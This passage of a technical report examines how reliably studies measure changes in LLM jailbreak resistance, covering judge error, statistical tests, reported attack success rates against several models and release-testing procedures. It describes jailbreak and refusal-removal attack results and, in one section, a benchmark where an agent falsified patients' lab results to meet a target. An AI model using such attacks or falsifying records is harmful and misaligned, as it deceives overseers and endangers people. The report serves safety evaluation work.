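The rise to 58% did not recur when the researchers repeated the LAA test with two other collections of requests. Llama-2-7B's ASR was 0% in the default state and under all five personalities. They scored those replies by searching for refusal phrases. In a validation sample, this method had wrongly counted about half of the harmless replies as successful attacks, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to LAA was more consistent. Its ASR fell from 97% to as low as 69% on one collection and from 90% to 60%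 on the other.

The meaning of the system prompt seems to matter more than its exact wording. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality and tested them on Llama-2-13B under LAA, where the default ASR was 14%. The openness paraphrases averaged 46.8% and the agreeableness ones 18.4%. The five traits ranked in the same order as with the original wording.

They also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Llama-2-13B's ASR ranged from 4% with the performance engineer prompt to 64% with the philosophy tutor prompt. All 15 raised Llama-2-7B's ASR, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. Every personality had also raised it, so for this model and attack, changing the default may matter more than the new prompt's content.

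Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and LAA already succeeded at least 88% of the time against five of the seven in their default state. The study therefore shows that an ordinary system prompt can greatly change ASR in some older models, but it gives little idea of how much ASR would change in current ones.

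## Telling a real change in resistance from measurement error

The largest change Park and colleagues found, from 2% to 58%, did not recur when they tried other sets of requests. A sceptic could argue that many of the changes reported in this field would also disappear with other requests. In most of the experiments, researchers trained or compressed a model once, tested it on a few hundred prompts and scored the replies with one judge model. Each of these choices can make the attack success rate (ASR) differ between two equally resistant versions.

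### How equally resistant models can get different scores

A model that picks its tokens partly at random may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, note that GPT-4's replies varied even with the temperature set to zero, and they drew ten replies to each prompt. Kaya's 8-bit control showed that changes too slight to matter also flip individual verdicts. Training adds another source of chance. Two of Fraser and colleagues' runs differed only in their random seed but ended nine points apart.

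Judge models often disagree. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, five leading models from five companies judged the same 6,840 suspected jailbreaks. The judge with the strictest standard for harm confirmed 20.0% of them, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

A judge that makes the same errors on both versions does limited damage. Suppose it catches a share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true ASR is *p*, the measured ASR is

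*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If the judge catches the same share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags the same share *f* of harmless ones for both versions of a model, the measured gap in attack success rate (ASR) is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap, so a real shift looks smaller. The judge's errors can also create a false shift if the change to the model alters the style of its replies. Suppose both versions have a true ASR of 2% and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies. If it wrongly flags 2% of the old version's harmless replies but 10% of the new version's, measured ASR rises from 3.8% to 11.6% even though the true ASR is unchanged.

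Testing with a small set of prompts can miss a real change in resistance as well as suggest a false one. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 45 times in 240 on the original model and 52 times in 240 on the copy trained on legal text. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 percentage points, even if all the attempts are treated as independent. The small difference they found after training on this harmless data therefore does not rule out a rise in attack success from 19% to 29%.

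Researchers who make many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Park and colleagues compared five personality prompts with the default in 21 combinations of model and attack, making 105 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of these could look significant even if the prompts had no effect.

Reusing attacks that worked on an old version of a model favours the new version. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 jailbreak prompts, each with a 10% chance of working on any attempt, and keeps the 100 or so that work. If the tester runs those again on the same model, only about ten will work. Running them on an equally resistant new version would therefore show the attack success rate falling from 100% to about 10%.

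Attacks can also exploit features of one model. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models had more similar activations on harmless prompts. Old attacks should therefore transfer better to a lightly fine-tuned copy than to a heavily retrained release. However, Peng and colleagues found that adding slight random noise to a model's weights could disable prompts optimised against it.

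### Why safety scores need capability scores beside them

Some compressed copies scored a high ASR while writing gibberish, and a judge can also count a fine-tuned model's gibberish as a successful attack. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026) argues that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings as practitioners do, by how well the model performs its new task, and report that performance alongside safety. Otherwise, the learning rate and number of epochs are arbitrary, and papers that test the same remedy under different settings are hard to compare.

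The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets, with four combinations of settings, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Four of the datasets had answers a program could check. Each checkpoint replied to 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified as harmful. The figures for the tuned models come from the checkpoint that was most accurate on each task.

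| Model | Original | Maths problems, worked answers | Science questions, worked answers | Science questions, one-letter answers | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

All the models became more accurate at their tasks, and most of the increases in harmful replies were small. Qwen3-4B began with by far the highest rate of harmful replies, and its rate fell by 13 to 22 points on three of the four tasks. The largest increases, of 22 and 29 points, came from the two Qwen models trained to answer with one letter. The researchers read replies from models trained this way and found that many were a single letter, even in response to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these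 letters unsafe. Much of the apparent loss of safety was probably a loss of the ability to answer, since a single letter gives no harmful help.

The same error can make a remedy look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts fine-tuning updates to bring them closer to the direction of the original safety training. On Qwen3-4B with one-letter answers, it cut the share of replies judged harmful from 48.7% to 4.5%. But it also made the replies more coherent, so the 44-point drop does not measure restored refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B with worked science answers, where incoherence was not a problem, the safest version lowered the harmful share only from 3.6% to 3.3% and reduced accuracy by six points.

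The choice of test could reverse a conclusion. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B had a harm rate well below its original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on another collection. The choice of judge also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs, but a second judge, which checks only for compliance, recorded an overall rise.

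The critique applies most strongly to results from tasks with very short answers. It applies much less to the damage from general instruction data such as Alpaca, because models trained on it still write full replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of every model's replies, which would flag one-letter answers but cannot show whether a fluent answer is useful to a criminal. Their rule for choosing checkpoints also affects the result. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined, while accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer who stops early to save money may release a less safe model than the table suggests.

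### Paired tests and sample size

The simplest way to guard against chance differences is a paired comparison, in which a tester runs the same prompts, say 500 of them, on both versions of the model.

| | New version refuses | New version gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 477 | 13 |
| Old version gives harmful help | 3 | 7 |

The old version's ASR is 10 in 500, or 2%, and the new version's is 20 in 500, or 4%. McNemar's test ignores the 484 prompts on which the versions agree, because they carry no information about which version is weaker. If the two were equally resistant, each of the other 16 prompts would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other. The test statistic compares the two counts:

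(13 − 3)² / (13 + 3) = 6.25

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, but with so few changed prompts, an exact calculation is safer. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin have a 2.1% chance of splitting at least as unevenly as 13 to 3, so the rise is unlikely to be luck. Treating the same results as two separate samples of 500 would give a *p*-value of about 6%, too high to rule out chance. Pairing helps because some prompts are much harder to resist than others, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that variation.

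McNemar's test also accounts for verdicts that flip at random. These flips go in both directions, so they increase the denominator of the test statistic but tend to cancel in the numerator. This makes a real shift harder to detect without making a false positive more likely.

If the tester can't pair the prompts, the number needed for each model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

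Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true ASRs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model. It gives about 135 for a rise from 2% to 10%, and about 6,500 for a rise from 20% to 22%. A paired test would need about 630 prompts for the rise from 2% to 4% if outcomes changed at the rates in the example above.

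A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If the true ASR is *p*, the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^100. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so a tester who sees no successes can be 95% confident only that ASR is below about 3%. For *n* attempts with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a tester would need about 3,000 such attempts to bring it down to 0.1%.

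These calculations account only for chance variation in the prompts and replies. A significant result for two checkpoints shows that those checkpoints differ on prompts of that kind. Showing that the training method caused the difference takes several training runs with different seeds. Adding more prompts also won't correct a judge whose errors differ between versions.

### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

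Franco's study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence is large enough that chance is a minor concern. It tested all three models with two of its attacks, adaptive tree search and one-shot persuasion, on the same 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attempt as a success if at least four of the five judges called the reply harmful. The last two rows of the table combine the results of both attacks under different rules.

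| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. McNemar's statistic for this difference is at least 564²/630, or about 505, which is its value if no request succeeded against both models. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. The test assumes that requests are independent, and requests on similar subjects are not fully independent, but persuasion's success rate rose in all ten of the study's harm categories.

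Lenient judging does not explain the rise either. The ratio between the two Fable models grows as the rule gets stricter, from 2.2 when one judge's vote is enough to 5.0 when all judges must agree. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain. Fable 5.1 looks weaker under the study's main rule, but Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker if one or two votes are enough.

No one has checked a large number of the verdicts by hand. When Franco read a random sample of unanimous verdicts on persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these went on to supply the requested content, so a judge that read only the opening would have missed this.

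The most serious weakness is that the attacker changed. An uncensored version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and an uncensored Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco gives three reasons to think this does not explain the whole gap. First, the two attackers are of similar size and come from the same family. Second, a better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1. Third, a better attacker should help tree search and persuasion about equally, but the gap was far larger for persuasion.

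The third reason is weaker than Franco suggests. He describes the gap under tree search as exactly zero once unanswered prompts are set aside, but his own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. An attacker that writes better might also help persuasion more than tree search, because persuasion relies entirely on the first wording, while a search can correct a poor start. The results for Opus 4.8 offer some reassurance that the older attacker could write persuasive prompts, since its persuasion worked seven times as often on that model as on Fable 5. The newer attacker's prompts would have to be 18 times as effective against an unchanged model to account for the entire rise. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done this.

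Unanswered prompts explain little of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) under persuasion from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 gave no reply to roughly 3,000 of the 7,826 persuasion prompts. If it had answered them all and been jailbroken on them as often as Fable 5.1 was on the prompts it answered, its ASR would have been about 4%, still well below Fable 5.1's 7.63%. Under tree search, however, much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying.

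Some of that silence may come from classifiers, which are systems separate from the model that Anthropic uses to block requests to Fable about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they also block some harmless requests. It later reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1. But looser screening for cyberattacks cannot explain much of the rise in persuasion, because only nine of the 597 successes concerned cybersecurity.

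The system behind the name "Fable 5" also changed over time. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Neither change came with a new version number, so two people who tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's service a month apart could have got different results from the same weights.

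### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a shift in the same direction as Franco's result, but a much smaller one. The company tested plainly worded harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful help in 3.1% of its replies and Fable 5.1 in 5.3%. The margins of error are well under one percentage point for both models. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for these tests, so changes to the classifiers cannot explain the difference.

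On claude.ai, the company's own chat service, the rates were 0.46% and 0.47%. That service adds a system prompt with safety instructions, which removed the difference on this test. A company that uses the model through the API, the interface for software developers, writes its own system prompt and may not get the same protection.

Part of the 2.3-point rise may come from strict grading. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave related details to reduce harm, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as failures, even ones that discouraged drug use.

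Anthropic's reviewers also noticed something close to what Franco measured. In long conversations, the new model seemed somewhat more open than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers did not quantify this difference, but they observed it without using Franco's attacker model, so the change of attacker is less likely to explain the whole effect Franco measured.

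With the safeguards on, Anthropic found the two versions about equally resistant to cyber misuse. Its test gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model per task and let it return to earlier points in the conversation. Franco also found that attacks in this domain had little success against either Fable model, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

No public source explains why Fable 5.1 became easier to persuade. The system card describes its training only in general terms, as pre-training followed by further training towards the values in Anthropic's published constitution for the model. The cause could be new data, a different balance between helpfulness and caution, or a larger retraining than readers would expect from the version number. Comparing the two versions therefore provides good evidence that a point release can weaken resistance, but doesn't show which small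 change does so. Franco's comparison also stops at Fable 5.1, so it cannot show whether the weakness to persuasion lasted in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Other released versions

Anthropic also reports mixed changes in its other models. It found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but slightly more likely to go along with a harmful system prompt or to continue a reply that someone else had begun. In multi-turn tests, it found Opus 5 broadly similar to Opus 4.8, except that Opus 5 sometimes gave too much detail in answers meant to reduce harm.

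Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, covering nine families of models from different developers. They gave agents 40 office and laboratory tasks in which they could reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified. It changed the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task came in two wordings, and four judge models scored the agents' actions.

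Four of the nine newer models broke rules more often than their predecessors, and five did so less often. To see which changes could be chance, the researchers drew 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two versions on those tasks. They did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results excluded zero for only two families:

| Family | Older version | Newer version | Change in points (95% interval) |
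|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |

The changes in the other seven families, from a fall of 11.8 points to a rise of 4.5, could all be due to chance. In the same study, pairing results by task revealed a difference between two models whose separate intervals overlap. Grok 4.20 broke rules more often than Qwen3.6-27B by 19.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 32.9. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, but with only 40 tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 8.8%.

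The study supports only the claim that a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily behave more safely than an older one. It didn't measure jailbreak resistance, because nobody attacked the agents or asked them for harmful help. A model could resist every jailbreak and still falsify records to meet a target.

### Which reported shifts survive

The sharp drop in refusals after training on harmful data holds up under every check. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, successful attacks rose from 45 to 148 out of 240, an increase of 43 percentage points with a margin of error of about eight. Other researchers found losses of resistance at least as large with different models and requests.

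The finding that harmless instruction data weaken refusal also holds up, but mainly for plainly worded requests. Cao and colleagues saw refusal weaken in all 21 of their Alpaca runs on seven models, which luck with one seed or one set of prompts cannot explain. The evidence that such data make a commercially trained model more vulnerable to jailbreaks is much weaker, because the best direct test was too small to distinguish no effect from a substantial one. Researchers who claim an effect from training on multiple-choice or yes/no data need to check that the model can still write an answer.

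The large shifts after compression are real for particular copies of a model but do not hold across whole compression methods. Kadadekar's nine copies lost refusals while keeping the quality of their answers, so broken output is unlikely to explain the loss. However, Kaya's AWQ copy of a model that Kadadekar also tested showed no such loss under jailbreaks. In Xu and colleagues' results for rounded conversations, Qwen-2.5-7B's 90% loss of refusals fails the capability check, while Mistral-7B's 15% loss passes it. Shifts of a few points on 300 prompts, such as Agnihotri and colleagues' rise from 14.7% to 19.0% in harmful replies, could be due to chance.

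The 56-point rise that Park and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B is far too large to be chance, but it appeared on only one collection of 50 requests. The drop they found in Llama-3.1-8B under the same attack is more reliable because it also appeared on other collections.

Among released models, the evidence supports the finding that Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion, but not the eighteenfold size of the change, because the attacker changed too. Franco's finding that Fable 5 resisted better than Opus 4.8 has stronger support. Both models faced the same attacker, and Fable 5 came out ahead under every judging rule, although under tree search its lead came mostly from leaving prompts unanswered.

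## Testing for sensitivity before release

Outside researchers usually measure a change in jailbreak resistance after the changed model is public. The developer could find it sooner, because it has both versions, knows what it changed and can train extra copies. The six steps below mostly put tests that need fewer resources first, so the developer can skip the rest if the model fails early. The steps draw on published work, but nobody appears to have evaluated the whole sequence.

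### Six steps and their cost

The costs are based on 6,500 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless requests, as in the worked example below. A judge model also has to score every reply.

| Step | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| 1. List the changes that trigger a retest | A few hours of staff time |
| 2. Fix a reference version and a prompt set | 7,500 replies for each new reference |
| 3. Compare every build that will ship | 7,500 replies per build |
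| 4. Vary what should not matter | 7,500 to 15,000 replies per variant, plus a training run for each new seed or setting |
| 5. Rerun adaptive attacks | Up to 100,000 replies for 500 requests, with 100 attempts each on two versions |
| 6. Fine-tune copies on harmless data | Two training runs and 15,000 replies per dataset |

The list of triggers for retesting should be based on the kind of change, not its apparent size, because a minor version update can still make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats "instability under change" as a separate risk category, with causes that include new model versions, edited prompt templates and updated document collections. To catch changes in refusal, the list should also cover number formats, serving software, chat templates, new kinds of input such as images,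 and any separate classifier that screens requests.

A company that builds on a hosted model may not be told when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on faults in Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests while the interface stayed the same. The company therefore needs to run a short test on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

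The team should compare each new build with a reference version that passed the full test, and keep that reference fixed over several releases. If each build is instead compared with the previous one and may be one point worse, ten builds can add ten points to the attack success rate (ASR) without any of them failing. The team also keeps the judge model, sampling settings and default system prompt the same. The prompt set needs jailbreak prompts sorted by type of harm, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The team should avoid choosing prompts because they worked on the reference, since that would make almost any new version look safer.

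The third step is to test every build that customers will receive, including compressed copies. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, show why testing only the full-precision model is not enough. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number lists written by a copy that liked pandas. At 16 bits, the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for a control. Compressing the trained model to 4 bits raised its rate to about 64% with one method and lowered it to about 29% with another, although the two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size.

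The panda experiment measured a preference, not refusal, and that preference barely changed in models trained on text that stated it openly. But Kaya found a similar dependence on the exact rounding error when testing refusal. Kaya's 8-bit control is also worth copying, because if a build that should behave like the reference fails the test, the test is too noisy to judge the other builds.

In the fourth step, the team checks whether a good result was luck. It retrains the new version with other random seeds and slightly different settings, adds small random noise to the weights (as in the VISAGE score), and tries a range of ordinary system prompts. Changing the system prompt moved ASR by more than 50 points in some older models. The team then reports the average and the worst result. Because the worst of many noisy measurements exaggerates the problem, the team should retest the worst variant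 on fresh prompts before acting on it. For example, if 20 variants all had a true ASR of 5% and the team tested each on its own 500 prompts, the highest measured ASR would typically be close to 7%.

Adaptive attacks come next because they cost the most per request. The attacker has to start from scratch on each version. The attacker model and budget also have to stay the same, because a change of attacker was the main weakness in the comparison of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

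The last step applies only if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. The team fine-tunes the new version and the reference on the same harmless data, chosen to resemble what customers will use, and checks that both can still write a proper answer.

### Results from existing tools

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. The software measures how much of its refusal behavior a fine-tuned model has lost, offers repairs, and can hold back a model until it meets set thresholds. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four chat models on harmless data from up to five fields. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests.

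| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less after training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and barely changed another's. Training on maths did the least damage here, although it did the most in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. A developer therefore cannot tell from the subject of a customer's data whether it is safe to train on.

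The results also depended on the choice of requests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard collection. Averaging over seven collections hides such a gap, and testing on only one could miss the damage.

In another demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that cited a protected trait, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

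Seth and colleagues' fair-lending test probably had 24 prompts, since every percentage they report for it is a multiple of 1/24. The original model would then have refused only two, so the loss of refusals that they call a collapse is weak evidence that general tests can miss damage in the field where a company will use the model. The rise in biased justifications, from 16 replies to 23, is better evidence.

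A high refusal rate on harmful requests is not enough, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. In SafeTune, training on code reduced Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Editing the finished weights raised it to 68.0%, repeating the training with a safety constraint raised it to 89.0%, and training the model to avoid harmful replies raised it to 99.1%. The last two rates are higher than the original model's. SafeTune therefore separately measures refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. It also measures capability, and found that one repair reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero.

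*TamperBench*, a set of tests for open models, addresses a different weakness of one-off tests, which is that their results depend on the training settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights in nine ways. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, and the other seven were deliberate attempts to remove refusal. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result from those that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

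In every model, at least one method produced a score above 0.74. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deliberate attacks averaged 0.85 and training on harmless data averaged 0.35. Harmless data can do real damage with unlucky settings, though far less than an attacker can. These figures are probably a little high, because each is the largest of up to 40 noisy results.

The method depends on limiting how much capability a model can lose. When the researchers removed this limit, the search favoured settings that ruined some models. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so even when it complied with harmful requests, its answers would have been little use to a criminal.

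Whether a defence seemed to work also depended on the strength of the test. A defence called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened form of harmful fine-tuning. Against the full-strength version, every model still scored 0.82 or higher with either Booster or the other tuned defence.

The main comparison alone comes to 7,560 trials, which few developers could run for each update. A developer testing only the two harmless methods on one model needs 80 trials.

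Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose regression tests for companies that use a hosted model and cannot retrain it. These tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The company writes measurable rules for the model's behaviour, groups its tests by type of risk and holds back an update for review if any group misses its threshold.

In a small trial, researchers gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from one model to the next, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. A function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service, but with so few runs it could be chance. The trial did not test jailbreaks, and the researchers set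 their thresholds by intuition, so it supports the design more than any particular threshold.

### Could internal measurements replace attack tests?

Attack tests are slow, depend on a judge model and cover only the attacks testers thought to run. A measurement inside the model could avoid these problems if it reliably predicted behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that changes inside a model can give early warning that its safety is declining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* followed Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 harmless instructions and measured how far the weights had moved along a "danger direction". Early in training, this movement grew from 0 to 6.0, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score later dropped below 1. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes similar checks on activations, such as whether harmful prompts still activate the region linked to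 refusal as strongly as before, and how far that region has rotated.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes one pass through the model per prompt and needs no reply or judge. It counts the words related to danger or refusal among those the model is ready to produce just before it answers. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt brings up more such words than a random harmless prompt that sounds alarming. Ordinary Qwen3-4B scored 0.97. A copy with the refusal direction removed scored 0.59 and gave harmful replies to 90% of harmful requests, so the check can detect severe damage.

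Prosvirnin and colleagues' check was less useful for compressed copies. In three Qwen3 models, a combined measure of danger recognition and willingness to comply worsened when the models were compressed to 4 bits, but the share of harmful replies stayed the same or fell slightly. The measure may have detected a hidden weakness, as the researchers suggest, or it may have given a false alarm. Their behavioural test used plainly worded requests, so an adaptive attack on the same copies would be a fairer way to decide. The researchers say that passing their check does not certify a model as safe and should be followed by attack tests.

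Kaya's measurements are more direct evidence against replacing attack tests. Kaya recorded how far each altered copy's activations had moved along the refusal direction just before the reply. The activations of a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had moved 0.80 towards compliance, and it continued harmful replies more often. But those of a copy with random noise had moved 0.66 and those of a copy in another 4-bit format 0.61, and neither copy had become more compliant. Under ordinary jailbreaks, the first 4-bit copy's activations moved further, by 1.42, but its compliance hardly changed.

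Across 15 copies of that model, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which was not statistically significant. Across 14 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, it was −0.54, which was just significant. But the Llama copy whose behaviour changed most had moved in the wrong direction.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of 20 fine-tuned models with those of their originals. Among models derived from one small Llama, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but was only weakly related to how much safety each model had lost. Some models had become much less safe even though their refusal direction had barely changed, so the paper does not use this similarity to decide which models to deploy.

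In Masud and Shefa's experiment, both 4-bit methods preserved over 99% of the weight change that had installed the panda preference, but one method strengthened the preference and the other weakened it.

Internal measurements are therefore most useful for choosing which builds to attack first and for helping to explain a failure. Every build should still go through attack tests, even if its measurements look good, and bad measurements are a reason to test it harder.

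### A release decision with numbers

A non-inferiority test, a method used in drug trials, requires evidence that a new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The team decides in advance on the largest rise in ASR it would accept, called the margin, and approves the new version only if the data rule out a larger rise. Many teams would instead approve a new version if it was not significantly worse than the old one, but that rule is easier to pass with a smaller test, because with few prompts almost no difference is statistically significant.

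Suppose the team runs *n* prompts on both versions. Let *b* be the number on which only the new version gives harmful help, and *c* the number on which only the reference does. Then

rise = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

upper limit = rise + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The new version passes if the upper limit is below the margin. A version whose true rise equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

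Kaya used a related test, which counted two versions as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference in attack success rate (ASR) lay within five percentage points of zero. When the tester supplied the opening of the reply, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B passed this test based on the judge model's verdicts. With the smaller set of human labels, the intervals were too wide to determine whether they passed. A five-point margin would also be too wide for most releases, since an ASR of 2% could rise to almost 7% and still pass.

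The margin should also vary with the type of harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that severe failures should have their own hard limits, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. In the invented example below, the team therefore allows a rise of only half a point for weapons but two points for fraud. It compares an update, candidate A, with the reference.

| Type of harm | Prompts | Only A gave harmful help | Only the reference did | Rise (points) | Upper limit | Margin | Result |
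|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3,000 | 9 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Cyberattacks | 1,500 | 14 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 31 | 12 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Fail |
| Hate speech | 1,000 | 12 | 21 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 | Pass |
| All prompts | 6,500 | 66 | 49 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | – |

Candidate A fails because of its fraud result. A team that looked only at the bottom row would see a rise of 0.3 points and probably release the candidate.

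Stricter margins require more prompts. For an equally resistant version to have an 80% chance of passing one test, the team needs about 6.2 × *d* / margin² prompts, where *d* is the share of prompts on which the versions differ. With the shares in the table, this is about 1,240 prompts for weapons and 670 for fraud. The example uses more because a version has to pass several tests at once.

The developer now adds safety training on fraud to produce candidate B, which the team tests on fresh prompts. Suppose B passes for weapons, cyberattacks and hate speech. The extra training might have made it refuse too much, so the team also gives both versions 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, allowing a margin of three percentage points for any rise in refusals. The reference refuses 60 and B refuses 75, a rise of 1.5 points. B alone refuses 38 of the requests and the reference alone refuses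 23, which puts the upper limit of the rise at 2.8 points, so B narrowly passes. A model that refused everything would meet every limit on ASR but fail this test, with a rise of 94 points.

The company wants to offer B at full precision and as a 4-bit copy. Both builds must stay within the margin of the full-precision reference, because the company has already accepted that version. The team gives the reference the same system prompts and fine-tuning as B, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the update. The table shows the results for fraud, with 1,000 prompts per row.

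| Variant of B | Only B gave harmful help | Only the reference did | Rise (points) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, default system prompt | 19 | 14 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
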